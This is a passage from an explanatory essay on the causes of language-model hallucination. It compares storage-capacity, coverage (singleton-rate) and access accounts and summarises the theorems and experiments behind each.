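These models stored only 0.17 bits per trained parameter with 208,896 added parameters, and 0.27 bits with 104,448. That is about 3.6 and 2.8 bits per fact, so halving the trained parameters reduced storage by only about a fifth. Guo and Li attribute the low figures to the fine-tuning method, which can make only limited adjustments to a frozen model. The result supports their distinction between a memory budget and the number of parameters, and it means that a model can show the predicted errors when the training method, rather than the model's size, limits its storage.

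In both sets of experiments, the models gave some falsehoods the same high scores as facts, which supports the prediction about the form of the errors. However, the storage budgets were very small. In the test where facts made up 0.3% of the strings and the two kinds of loss counted equally, the theoretical minimum was 1.6 bits per fact. At that budget, about a third of all falsehoods should share the facts' score. Guo and Li didn't test budgets of 10 or 20 bits per fact, where false positives should be rare. They also trained the models to judge statements, which is not how a chatbot learns to answer questions.

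### When rules compete with facts

Because rules and random facts share the same storage, learning more rules can raise the false-positive rate for facts. Xu and colleagues prove a bound for a model with a total budget of C bits. If the model accepts all n random facts, and these facts are sparse, then

C_rule + C_gen + n log₂(1/q) ≤ C.

C_rule is the least information the model must hold to identify the rules with a given accuracy. C_gen is the least information it must hold about which examples were in its training data. Xu and colleagues infer C_gen from the gap between the model's performance on those examples and on new ones.

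Suppose a model has 12 million bits for a million birthdays, or 12 bits each. If learning a set of rules takes 4 million of those bits, 8 bits per birthday remain, and the lowest possible false-positive rate rises sixteenfold, from 1 in 4,096 to 1 in 256. Even if the model learned every rule perfectly and performed as well on new examples as on old ones, it would still accept false birthdays.

Xu and colleagues looked for this competition by training transformers with 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters on an artificial network of entities and relations. Some facts were random, and others followed from two random facts and a rule, as "Carol is Alice's grandmother" follows from two facts about parents. The researchers trained the models to predict the next token, using only true facts. In one experiment, they varied the number of rules (16, 256 or 6,400) but kept the number of training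 facts the same, with 24,704 random ones each time.

They then replaced the right answer in each random fact with every possible wrong answer. They counted a wrong answer as a false positive if the model rated it at least as probable as the least probable true fact. Models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally produced more false positives than models of the same size that had to learn 16 or 256, though sufficiently large models produced none.

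In a second experiment, the share of training facts that followed from rules ranged from 25% to 95%. Small and medium-sized models generally needed an intermediate share to keep false positives low. Larger models were less sensitive to the share.

These results fit the idea of a shared budget, but the way false positives were counted allows another explanation. The least probable true fact sets the threshold for counting a wrong answer as a false positive, and the true facts include some that the model has to infer. If a model with 6,400 rules infers even one fact badly, the threshold drops and many more wrong answers pass. The number of false positives could then rise even if the model remembered the random facts just as well. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as qualitative and did not measure how much information the models used for rules and for facts.

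### How far the idealized tester resembles a language model

Guo and Li assume a closed world, in which training covers every fact and everything else on the list counts as false. This rules out the coverage account, which attributes errors to facts missing from the training data. If errors still occur, limited storage is enough to cause them. But the assumption doesn't hold for real models, whose training data leaves out many facts about the world, so we can't use the theorem to work out how many of their hallucinations come from limited storage.

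The tester also learns from labelled falsehoods, which ordinary pretraining doesn't provide. Next-word prediction partly makes up for this. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so a model that raises the probability of someone's true birthday must lower the probability of other continuations. This teaches the model about wrong dates for people in its training text, but not for people who never appear there. A real model may therefore invent such a person's birthday because it was never taught to reject false ones, even if it has storage to spare. But the models in Xu and colleagues' experiments were trained only on true facts, and their false positives still disappeared as the models grew, so labelled falsehoods don't seem necessary for a link between size and false positives.

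Judging statements also differs from generating them. A tester can give two birthdays for the same person a score of 0.996 each, but a generator whose memory doesn't distinguish the right date from one or two wrong ones has to divide the probability among them. It would give different answers if asked several times. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, though a model that had stored nothing about Kalai would do the same.

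Guo and Li's results apply only partly to generators. If a developer accepts an answer whenever the generator gives it enough probability, the whole system accepts or rejects answers, so the trade-off between false positives and over-refusal applies to it. Kalai and colleagues also connect generating statements with judging them, by treating hallucinations as errors in classifying statements as true or false. But the result about a single shared score applies only to a system trained with log loss to judge statements.

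### Would a sign of familiarity escape the bound?

The remaining assumption is that facts have no structure, so any statement on the list is as likely to be true as any other. Real birthdays have structure because each person has exactly one. If a model already stores which people it has birthdays for, it needs only 8.5 bits per person to store the date exactly, and it then accepts no wrong dates for those people. Guo and Li's tester accepts one wrong birthday for every 11 people even with 12 bits per fact.

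A data structure can achieve this without storing any names. It stores numbers chosen so that a fixed formula, applied to the name of anyone whose birthday the structure encodes, returns that birthday. This takes little more than 8.5 bits per person. The formula also returns a date for anyone else's name, but that date is meaningless. For each stranger, the structure accepts one of the 365 possible dates, so q is 1/365, exactly the rate that the theorem requires at 8.5 bits.

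The natural remedy is to keep a separate record of which people are in memory, so that the model can decline questions about anyone else. If this record is a filter that wrongly accepts one stranger's name in 256, it takes 8 bits per person. Adding the birthday brings the total to 16.5 bits, and q falls to 1 in about 93,000. The theorem again gives exactly this rate for 16.5 bits, so with one fact per person, keeping a separate record doesn't improve on the bound.

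A familiarity signal for each name beats the bound if the model stores several facts about each person. Suppose there are ten facts, each taking 8.5 bits. One signal covers all ten, so it adds only 0.8 bits per fact. The model then needs 9.3 bits per fact for a false-positive rate that would take 16.5 bits if the facts were scattered at random. The theorem doesn't apply because the facts are clustered, and a name with one true fact in memory probably has others. Real models appear to have internal signals of this kind.

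A signal that the model has stored facts about a person doesn't help when the fact in question is missing. The model may have stored a scientist's papers and employer but not the birthday, and the signal would then make it more likely to answer. To prevent this, the model would need a separate signal for the birthday, which would also take little storage. If a model has stored the birthdays of half the people it has facts about, in no particular pattern, recording which half takes one bit per person, compared with 8.5 bits for each birthday. For questions about these people, limited storage can explain why a birthday is missing, but a model that makes one up has either failed to learn a signal that takes little storage or failed to use it.

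## Which facts are lost when storage runs short?

Guo and Li's tester receives every fact equally often, so frequency gives no basis for favouring one over another. Real text mentions some facts millions of times and others once. If a model can't store them all, log loss determines which ones it can omit with the smallest penalty.

### Why common facts should come first

Storing a random fact of b bits reduces the loss by b bits each time the fact appears, so if it appears f times in the training text, storing it reduces the total loss by f × b bits. The reduction per bit of storage is therefore f, whatever the size of the fact. Storing a birthday that appears 1,000 times reduces the loss a hundred times more per bit than storing one that appears ten times.

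Choosing which facts to store is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker with a small bag wants to pack the most valuable load. When every item is small compared with the bag, it is best to pack them in order of value per unit of weight until the bag is full. A model that minimizes log loss with limited storage should likewise store the most frequent facts and none of the rest, with the cut-off at the frequency of the last fact that fits.

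As models grow, the cut-off should move to rarer facts, and how far it moves depends on how steeply the frequencies of facts fall. These frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to k^(−s). Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated s at 1.23 from 65,026 concepts in a catalogue of scholarly work. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, estimated s at between 1.35 and 1.5 for the knowledge in a large collection of web text, by comparing how loss fell on that text with how it fell on artificial data. If storage grows in proportion to parameters and facts take up similar space, a model ten times larger should be able to store facts that are 17 to 32 times rarer.

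### Grammar, then common knowledge, then rare knowledge

Pan and colleagues treat a language model as half of a compression scheme. Someone could transmit a text by sending the model and the corrections needed to turn its predictions into that text. A pattern is worth including in the model if it shortens the corrections by more than it lengthens the model. Grammar affects every sentence, so it is worth including first, followed by common knowledge and then rare knowledge.

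They make this precise with an artificial source of text that has a fixed grammar and a stock of knowledge that keeps growing. Each new sentence either draws on an existing item of knowledge, with a preference for items already in frequent use, or introduces a new one. After N training sentences, the avoidable loss per sentence is at most of the order of

K / N^(1−α) + G / N,

apart from logarithmic factors. G and K reflect the complexity of the grammar and of each item of knowledge, and α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when more of the knowledge is rare. With α = 0.7, which corresponds to a Zipf exponent of about 1.43, a hundred times more text shrinks the grammar term a hundredfold and the knowledge term only fourfold.

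In a second result, Pan and colleagues isolate the effect of storage by imagining a model built by someone who already knows the true frequencies and facts, so that a shortage of training data can't cause any errors. The only restriction is a limit of C bits. The avoidable loss then falls in proportion to C^(1−1/α), so with α = 0.7, ten times the storage reduces it by a factor of about 2.7. The most common items get enough bits that each contributes only a small remaining loss. Items that are rare enough get almost no bits, and their loss stays about as high as if the model had never encountered them.

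To test this, Pan and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies like the ones Allen-Zhu and Li used, except that some people appeared much more often than others. They sorted the people into four groups by frequency. As model size increased, the loss fell first for the most common group and last for the rarest. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, however many passes it made through the data. Pan and colleagues call these errors hallucinations, but the experiment measures which facts the model lacks and doesn't show whether it could have learned to say it didn't know them.

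They also pretrained models on web text and tested them on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. The smaller models failed on the less popular subjects, and larger models answered more of these questions correctly. This matches the prediction, though popularity was only a proxy for how often each fact appeared in the training text.

### Sudden thresholds

As a model grows, it should acquire facts of differing frequency gradually, but many facts with the same frequency should cross the cut-off for storage together because they all have the same value per bit.

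Gu, Lyu and colleagues studied this case in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). They trained models on invented biographies mixed with more complex text, and varied the model's size and the share of biographies. Below a critical share, a model memorized almost none of the biographies even after long training, but above it the number memorized rose rapidly. Increasing the model's size at a fixed share produced a similar jump. Pan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both relate this paper to their own results.

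Their explanation is the knapsack again. Suppose that biographies make up a small share r of the training text and are spread evenly over n people. A bit spent on one person lowers the average loss in proportion to r/n. A bit spent on the other text brings diminishing returns, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. If the loss on that text falls as A/C^a, where C is the storage already spent on it, the next bit saves about aA/C^(a+1). Biographies become worth storing when r/n exceeds this amount, so the critical share is roughly

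r* = n × aA / C^(a+1).

The critical share therefore falls as a power of model size, the kind of relationship Gu and colleagues report. If a were 0.5, for example, a model ten times larger would start to memorize biographies at about a thirtieth of the share. A small model could memorize no biographies from a mixture that works well for a large one, even if its parameters could hold many. Researchers who test on small models could then wrongly conclude that a source of facts is useless.

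### Storing more facts by training on fewer

If too many facts compete for storage, removing some of them should help a model learn the others. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) tested this prediction in *Cram Less to Fit More*. They show that when the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can hold, its accuracy falls below what its capacity would allow. The shortfall is worse when some facts appear more often than others.

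A model with too little storage can recall fewer facts than it has room for. A likely reason is that partial knowledge lowers log loss even when the model's answer is wrong. If all birthdays are equally common, storing part of every date reduces loss as much as using the same bits to store some dates in full, but it produces far fewer right answers. Repetition can also waste storage, because using extra bits to raise a very common fact's probability from, say, 99% to 99.9% reduces loss enough to be worthwhile but doesn't affect whether the model answers correctly.

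Ye and colleagues use each model's training loss to decide which facts to remove. According to the summary that accompanies *Cram Less to Fit More*, the method skips facts that take up space but can't be learned, and emphasizes rare facts that the model can learn. On partly artificial data, it raised accuracy to the capacity limit. On Wikipedia text, a model with 110 million parameters memorized 1.3 times as many facts as with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset.

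The gain supports the idea of competition, but the comparison with the larger model doesn't easily fit a simple version of the capacity account. With standard training, the larger model evidently memorized only about 1.3 times as many facts as a model less than a tenth its size. If both had been at their limits, that ratio should have been close to the ratio of their sizes. Unless the larger model had nearly run out of facts to learn, something besides its parameter count limited how many it memorized.

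Pan and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice about uneven frequencies. When all the people in their biographies were equally common, the loss stayed almost flat until the model reached a critical size, then dropped sharply. They suggest that uneven data may be better because it lets a model learn some facts before others. The two recommendations can both be right. Uneven frequencies help a model that can't store every fact to learn some of them fully, but if someone first cuts the list to what the model can store, even frequencies give every remaining fact a good chance of being learned.

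### Rare facts also get fewer exposures

Researchers knew that models do badly on rare facts well before they had these explanations. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. They found that accuracy rose with the number of these documents, across several sets of questions and in models of up to 176 billion parameters, and their evidence was causal as well as correlational. Larger models did better on rare facts, but they estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text. According to a summary by Pan and colleagues, Mallen and colleagues found in 2023 that even large models struggled with unpopular facts, and that a model that could look up documents sometimes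 beat a much larger one that couldn't.

Models have since learned much rarer facts, but they still lack some. Li asked successive models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o had learned that the contest existed but gave made-up names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from the 2023 contest, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from more than one year. Yet in Li's tests, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name both the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

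Smith and colleagues measured the effects of size and frequency together. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50, and checked almost 9,000 references against online catalogues. The instructions allowed no comments or explanations, so a model had little opportunity to express doubt. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

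quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where quality is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the references match real works, P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The two variables explained 60% of the variation in quality, and between 74% and 94% within single families of models. In the middle of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised quality by 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four families, while ten times as many publications raised it by about 0.08.

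None of these findings can distinguish between the capacity and coverage accounts. Both predict that accuracy falls with rarity, the capacity account because a rare fact is worth less storage, and the coverage account because it gives the training procedure fewer chances to adjust the parameters. The effect of size in existing models doesn't separate the two accounts either, since larger models can learn from fewer exposures and their developers often train them on more text. The later models that had learned about Hackergame may have been larger, or they may have been trained on more pages about it. Publication counts are also hard to interpret because, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, a topic with more publications has more facts to learn as well as more mentions of each.

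### Experiments that separate storage from exposure

Researchers can separate the storage and coverage explanations by keeping the number of exposures to each fact fixed while varying either model size or the number of facts. In its simplest form, the coverage account predicts that models of different sizes will learn the same facts equally well, and that models of one size will learn additional facts too.

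The second design supports the capacity account in small models. These models failed to learn everything when Lu and colleagues added company facts and when Morris and colleagues added random strings. Pruning tests the same idea less cleanly, because Ye and colleagues changed both the number of facts and the emphasis on those that remained.

Pan and colleagues' repeated passes over the training data gave every fact more exposures but left the relative frequencies unchanged. If the rare facts were missing only because the model had seen them too few times, it should have learned them after enough passes. It didn't, while a larger model learned facts below the smaller one's frequency cut-off. More exposures did help in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with irrelevant biographies, which slowed learning without taking up storage. More exposures therefore seem to help when a fact is under-trained,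 but not when the storage is filled with material that reduces the training loss more.

Xu and colleagues used the first design in their experiment with artificial relations. They trained every model on all the random facts, so missing data can't explain why the smaller models accepted false statements and the largest did not.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) used the same design in more realistic pretraining. They trained models from the open OLMo family, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into this text at fixed rates, from about 1,000 examples per training batch to one every ten batches. One task was to compare two of 100 arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order. The other was addition that wraps around, as on a clock. At the lower rates, only the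 larger models learned the tasks, although every model saw the examples equally often.

Model size therefore matters even when exposure is equal. But small models probably don't fail for lack of space, because the hidden order of 100 tokens contains only log₂(100!) ≈ 525 bits, and a model with 20 million parameters could store 40 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to competition during training. Each example of the rare task adjusts the parameters to fit that task, but in a small model the updates from ordinary text undo the adjustment before the next example arrives. A large model learns ordinary text well enough that the updates from it become weak, so the adjustments for the rare task persist and accumulate.

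They measured this interference by comparing the direction of the updates from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the comparison task. The average overlap, where 0 means unrelated, was 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters, though it varied widely from batch to batch. In a model with one billion parameters, it was almost exactly 0.

The knapsack argument is consistent with part of this. In a simplified mathematical version of the experiment, Huang and colleagues prove that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest product of task frequency and contribution to the task. The network drops a rare task however little room it needs, just as a low-value item stays out of a knapsack full of more valuable ones. Training that network ten times longer didn't recover the rare tasks.

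Huang and colleagues also found that models learned worse when the same total number of examples came in bursts with wider gaps between them, up to 100 batches in the OLMo experiments. Neither storage nor coverage, as usually stated, predicts this difference, because the size of the model, the number of exposures and the value of the task per bit were all unchanged. What a model retains also depends on how much it forgets between exposures, and an obscure fact on the web is likely to have long gaps between its few mentions.

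Both tasks in the experiment by Huang and colleagues follow rules that a model can learn from some examples and apply to others. Huang and colleagues didn't run the experiment with random facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other examples. Xu and colleagues, and separately Pan and colleagues, tested random facts, but with far smaller models and artificial data. Their results show that a shortage of storage can push out facts a model has seen many times, but not how many of the obscure facts a trillion-parameter model lacks are missing for that reason.

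## Would a model with unlimited storage still hallucinate?

Guo and Li's theorem assumes that training covers every fact, but real training text has gaps. Many people's birthdays appear nowhere on the web, and extra storage can't supply a fact that was missing from the training text. The coverage account attributes hallucinations to such gaps. Its central theorem, which holds for a model with any number of parameters, estimates how often a well-trained model can be expected to make things up.

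### Estimating what the training text leaves out

Suppose a body of text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times. Forty famous people have 20 mentions each, and 200 other people have one each. If someone adds another mention from the same kind of source, how likely is it to be about a person who isn't in the text yet?

The text can't list the people it omits, but it contains enough information for an estimate. Remove one of the 1,000 mentions at random. The person it concerns is missing from the other 999 only if this was their sole mention, which is true of 200 mentions in 1,000. The chance that a new mention concerns a new person is therefore about 20%. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which builds on an idea of Alan Turing's. It uses the singleton rate, which some papers call the monofact rate:

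singleton rate = (number of facts that appear exactly once) / (number of mentions of all facts).

The denominator is the number of mentions, so the rate here is 20% even though 200 of the 240 people (83%) appear only once. The estimate works no matter how unevenly the mentions are spread, and its error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of mentions.

### Why a calibrated model makes up facts

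Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turn this estimate into a lower limit on hallucination. They consider arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the training text contains only true statements and that the model generates new statements without a prompt. A model is calibrated here if the statements it gives a certain probability occur in real text about that often, on average.

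If 20% of real birthday mentions concern people outside the training text, a calibrated model has to devote roughly 20% of its own birthday statements to such people. It can't tell their true birthdays from the 364 wrong dates, so nearly all of these statements are false. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

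where n is the number of training documents. The third term on the right is tiny for lunches, because the plausible falsehoods about who ate what, where and when vastly outnumber the facts. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 82%, so this version of the bound says nothing useful about a 20% singleton rate.

Kalai and colleagues later proved a tighter version, which also allows for questions and for "I don't know" as a valid answer. For birthdays it becomes

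hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the lower limit is 18.0%.

No proof could raise this lower limit much, because a learner can come close to it. In the supplement to their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorizes every answer in its training data. When asked about a person not in that data, it answers "I don't know" as often as the source text does and otherwise picks a date at random. Its hallucination rate in the same example is at most 20.1%. About a fifth of its answers are false, even though it has all the storage it needs and makes no mistakes about facts in its training data.

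The learner makes errors about people who never appear in the training data. It has memorized the birthdays of people who appear once, and these singletons only help to estimate how often the unseen people come up.

More text doesn't necessarily reduce the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that when frequencies follow a power law, a constant share of items often appears exactly once, however large the dataset becomes. A larger crawl of the web adds mentions of people already in the data, but also obituaries and meeting notes about new ones. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training text, which can leave a fact with a single mention. The bound is lower for facts such as country capitals, which appear many times each. Their singleton rate is close to zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to get them wrong.

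The theorem also assumes that the training text gives no clue about which unseen statements are likely to be true. Some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learns their habits can guess Tuesday's lunch correctly without having read about it. Kalai and Vempala allow some unseen statements to be more plausible than others, but the bound weakens as these differences grow.

### From judging statements to generating them

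Kalai and colleagues derive their version from a more general result, which links generating statements to judging whether they are valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors, picked at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

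generation error rate ≥ 2 × test error rate − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text.

The factor of two comes from adding up the two kinds of mistake on the test:

- **Errors that the model accepts.** Each appears in the test with probability 1/(2E), because errors make up half the test. The model generates it with probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as often.
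- **True statements that the model rejects.** Suppose that these make up 20% of real text and so 10% of the test. If the model is calibrated, it also gives 20% of its probability to statements it rejects. The true ones among them get at most 1/E each, or V/E in total, so the model spends the rest of the 20% on errors. That is again about twice their share of the test.

For people missing from the training data, the proof also treats the true birthday as if it were picked at random after training ends, because nothing in the model can depend on a date it never saw. The model's expected error rate on the test for such a person is then one half, whatever dates it accepts. If these people account for 20% of mentions, they add 10 percentage points to the test error rate, and doubling this gives a generation error rate of about 20%.

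Calibration matters only for the true statements that the model rejects. Suppose a model memorized everything in its training data and answered "I don't know" to every other question. It would fail to recognize the missing 20% of true answers, but it would never generate a false answer. It would also be miscalibrated by about 0.2, because real text gives the answer in those cases, and subtracting δ = 0.2 reduces the lower limit to zero.

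Including "I don't know" in the training text doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated model learns how often writers decline to answer, which depends on what the writers know. A biographer who gives a date of birth usually knows it, so a model that imitates biographies learns to give a date at that point whether or not it has learned the right one. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, though Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstaining.

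### Where storage enters the same theorem

The link between judging and generating holds whatever causes the model to misjudge statements. Missing data is one cause, and a model unsuited to the task is another. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two and so has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way. If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. A shortage of storage would have a similar effect, because every model of a given size would make some minimum number of mistakes when judging statements.

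Even supporters of the coverage account consider other causes for made-up references. Most publications appear in several places, such as catalogues, other papers and their authors' web pages, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet language models have been notorious for making up references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, because the parameters must encode much besides titles. Kalai and colleagues say that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models give more accurate references fits both suggestions, although larger models may also need fewer mentions to learn a title.

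### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts, drawn with repetition, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate (the share of generated facts that were false) rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50%. It stayed below the singleton rate, as the theorem allows, because miscalibration rose too.

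A bigram model is a poor stand-in for a system with unlimited storage. It picks a genre based only on the director, so it can combine parts of two true facts into a false one even if it has counted every pair correctly. Miao and Kearns therefore also fine-tuned four older language models, two T5 models and two GPT-2 models, on invented biographies. At lower singleton rates, the models again hallucinated less and also learned faster.

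However, both experiments kept the size of the training set fixed, so a lower singleton rate also meant fewer different facts to store. In the biography experiment, nearly all of the 10,000 training examples were about different people at the highest rate, 99.8%, but they covered at most about 5,800 people at the lowest, 15.5%. The capacity account also predicts fewer errors when there is less to store. To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to vary the number of unseen facts while keeping the number of training facts fixed.

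Miao and Kearns then tested the role of calibration by repeating some training examples extra times, which makes a model overconfident about them. At a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each during the last third of the smaller T5 model's training. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%, as one would expect from the theorem if miscalibration rises. Accuracy on direct questions stayed near its earlier level, while an otherwise identical model without the extra repetition kept improving slowly.

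The method probably changed which facts the model generated more than which facts it had learned. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in free generation, where a model can avoid errors by generating mostly facts it has learned well, and they suggest that the extra repetition had this effect. A model can't do this when a user asks for a particular person's birthday. The benefit also depended on the type of model. In both GPT-2 models, whose general design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. Under the theorem, a miscalibrated model can hallucinate less, but it won't necessarily do so.

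### When confident errors about strangers appear

The calibrated learner in Kalai and colleagues' proof spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, so it guesses without confidence. Real models sometimes assign high probability to a single date for an unfamiliar person, which the singleton bound doesn't explain. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed how such confidence develops. They trained models, most with 44 million parameters, on invented biographies and tracked the models' predictions about both the people in the training data and 16,000 people who weren't in it.

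The models learned in three phases. They quickly learned which birthdays, cities and employers were common overall. Their performance then levelled off at the best possible without any knowledge of individuals. During this plateau, which lasted longer when there were more people, the models developed the internal connections needed to look up a fact from a name. They then began to learn facts about individuals.

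The models began making confident errors about strangers at almost the same time as they gained this knowledge. Until then, their predictions for a stranger followed the overall frequencies, which is the best a model can do without information. Shortly after the plateau, their loss on strangers rose above the level of guessing from those frequencies, which means they were giving high probabilities to wrong answers. They were still less confident about strangers than about people in the training data, so their probabilities were some guide to which answers to trust.

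Limited storage is unlikely to be the cause. The default training data covered 64,000 people. If each person's details take about 50 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's similar biographies, the full set takes about 3 million bits. A model with 44 million parameters could hold 88 million bits, at 2 bits per parameter.

The singleton bound doesn't predict these errors either. Each person appeared repeatedly in training, so the singleton rate was close to zero. A model could be perfectly calibrated on biographies of those people, but the strangers were not among them. The errors probably arose because every name in training belonged to someone with learnable facts, so log loss never penalized a model for treating an unfamiliar name like a familiar one. The experiment may exaggerate the problem in this respect, because real text keeps introducing new people, and training on it penalizes confident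 guesses about them.

Limited storage could still make the problem worse. Zucchet and colleagues speculate that if a network of fixed size has to store facts about more people, its internal representations of their names will move closer together. An unfamiliar name would then be harder to tell from a known one, and the gap in the model's confidence between the two would narrow. They leave this for future work.

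They also found that developers can't easily fill gaps in coverage after pretraining. When they fine-tuned a model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the original ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped it recover but didn't prevent the initial loss. Further training worked better on people the model had already seen, but only rarely. In one test, accuracy on such people rose from about 50% to nearly 70% without a similar loss of knowledge.

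### What the impossibility theorems prove

Under other theorems, too, hallucination is unavoidable even with unlimited storage. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use Georg Cantor's method of diagonalization. They list all the models in some class, at every stage of training, alongside a list of all possible questions. They define an imaginary world in which the right answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the right answer to the second question differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is wrong about at least one question in this world. With a small change to the construction, each model is wrong about every question from some point on.

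The proof covers any computable model, regardless of its size or how long it is trained. But the imaginary world is built to make the models on the list fail, and the proof gives no reason to think that birthdays or book titles follow such a pattern. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli also concede that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, and that the theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge.

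In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove a trade-off between accuracy and variety. A generator sees more and more valid examples from an unknown set and has to produce new ones. It is consistent if it eventually stops producing invalid examples, and it has breadth if it can eventually produce every valid one. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had shown that a generator can achieve consistency alone whenever the unknown set comes from a countable list of candidates. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for most such lists, a large class of generators, including next-word predictors, can't achieve both consistency and breadth.

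Suppose the valid examples are either all whole numbers, positive and negative, or all whole numbers from some unknown minimum upwards. After any finite number of examples, both possibilities remain open. A generator that never goes below the lowest number it has seen makes no errors, but it never covers the whole set if there is no minimum. If it goes lower to cover more of the set, it will produce invalid numbers whenever there is a minimum.

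The conflict disappears if the generator also sees examples labelled as invalid, since a single invalid number would show that a minimum exists. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that these negative examples make both consistency and breadth achievable for every countable list, and they suggest that post-training feedback could provide them. Guo and Li's tester also learns from labelled falsehoods but still accepts some of them because its storage is limited.

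Neither theorem establishes how often a chatbot will be wrong. A model that answers only when it has good evidence gives up some breadth, which most users would accept in exchange for fewer false answers. A model with a search engine can look up facts that its training text omitted. Kalai and Vempala's bound gives a rate only for models that stay calibrated to their training text, and they warn against reading it as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

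### Facts never seen and facts not stored

In Kalai and colleagues' theorem, the model can have any amount of storage, and the errors come from facts missing from its training data. The lower limit on errors disappears when the singleton rate is zero, as it is when training covers every fact as often as necessary. Guo and Li's theorem assumes such training, and the errors come from having too few bits to store each fact. Its lower limit approaches zero as the number of bits per fact grows, so it would vanish with unlimited storage.

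Neither theorem strictly covers a fact that appears only once or twice in the training text. A perfect memorizer with enough storage would keep it, but in experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li and by Lu and colleagues, models needed far more exposures to learn facts reliably. The broader coverage account also includes these facts, on the grounds that ordinary training doesn't show them to the model often enough.

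Reducing one shortage can also worsen the other. If developers add text about people a model had never encountered, questions about those people no longer concern missing facts, so the limit from coverage falls. But if the memory budget stays the same, each birthday gets fewer bits and the limit from storage rises, as it does when rules take up part of the budget.

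## Are missing facts absent from the model or only out of reach?

The capacity and coverage accounts both assume that when a model gets a fact wrong, its parameters don't hold that fact. According to the access account, the parameters often do hold it, but the question doesn't elicit it, much as a person can know a name but be unable to recall it. Such errors would persist even if a model had ample storage and every fact appeared many times in its training data.

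The main evidence comes from Calderon and colleagues, who tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested separately whether a model had stored each fact and whether it could answer questions about that fact.

### Testing storage and recall separately

One of the facts concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band formed in 1985 by bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again. To test whether each model had stored this fact, Calderon and colleagues gave it the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asked it to continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question asking for the bassist. The passages averaged 116 words and did not contain the answer.

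Four questions tested recall without the passage. Two direct questions, worded differently, asked for the bassist who formed Love and Money with the three musicians. Two reverse questions gave Paterson's name and asked for the band. Each question also had a multiple-choice version.

The models answered every question eight times. A model's grade on a question was the share of right answers among those that were clearly right or wrong. The two central definitions are:

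- A model **encodes** a fact if its grade is above 50% on at least one of the two tasks with the passage.
- A model **knows** a fact if its grade is above 50% on all four questions without the passage.

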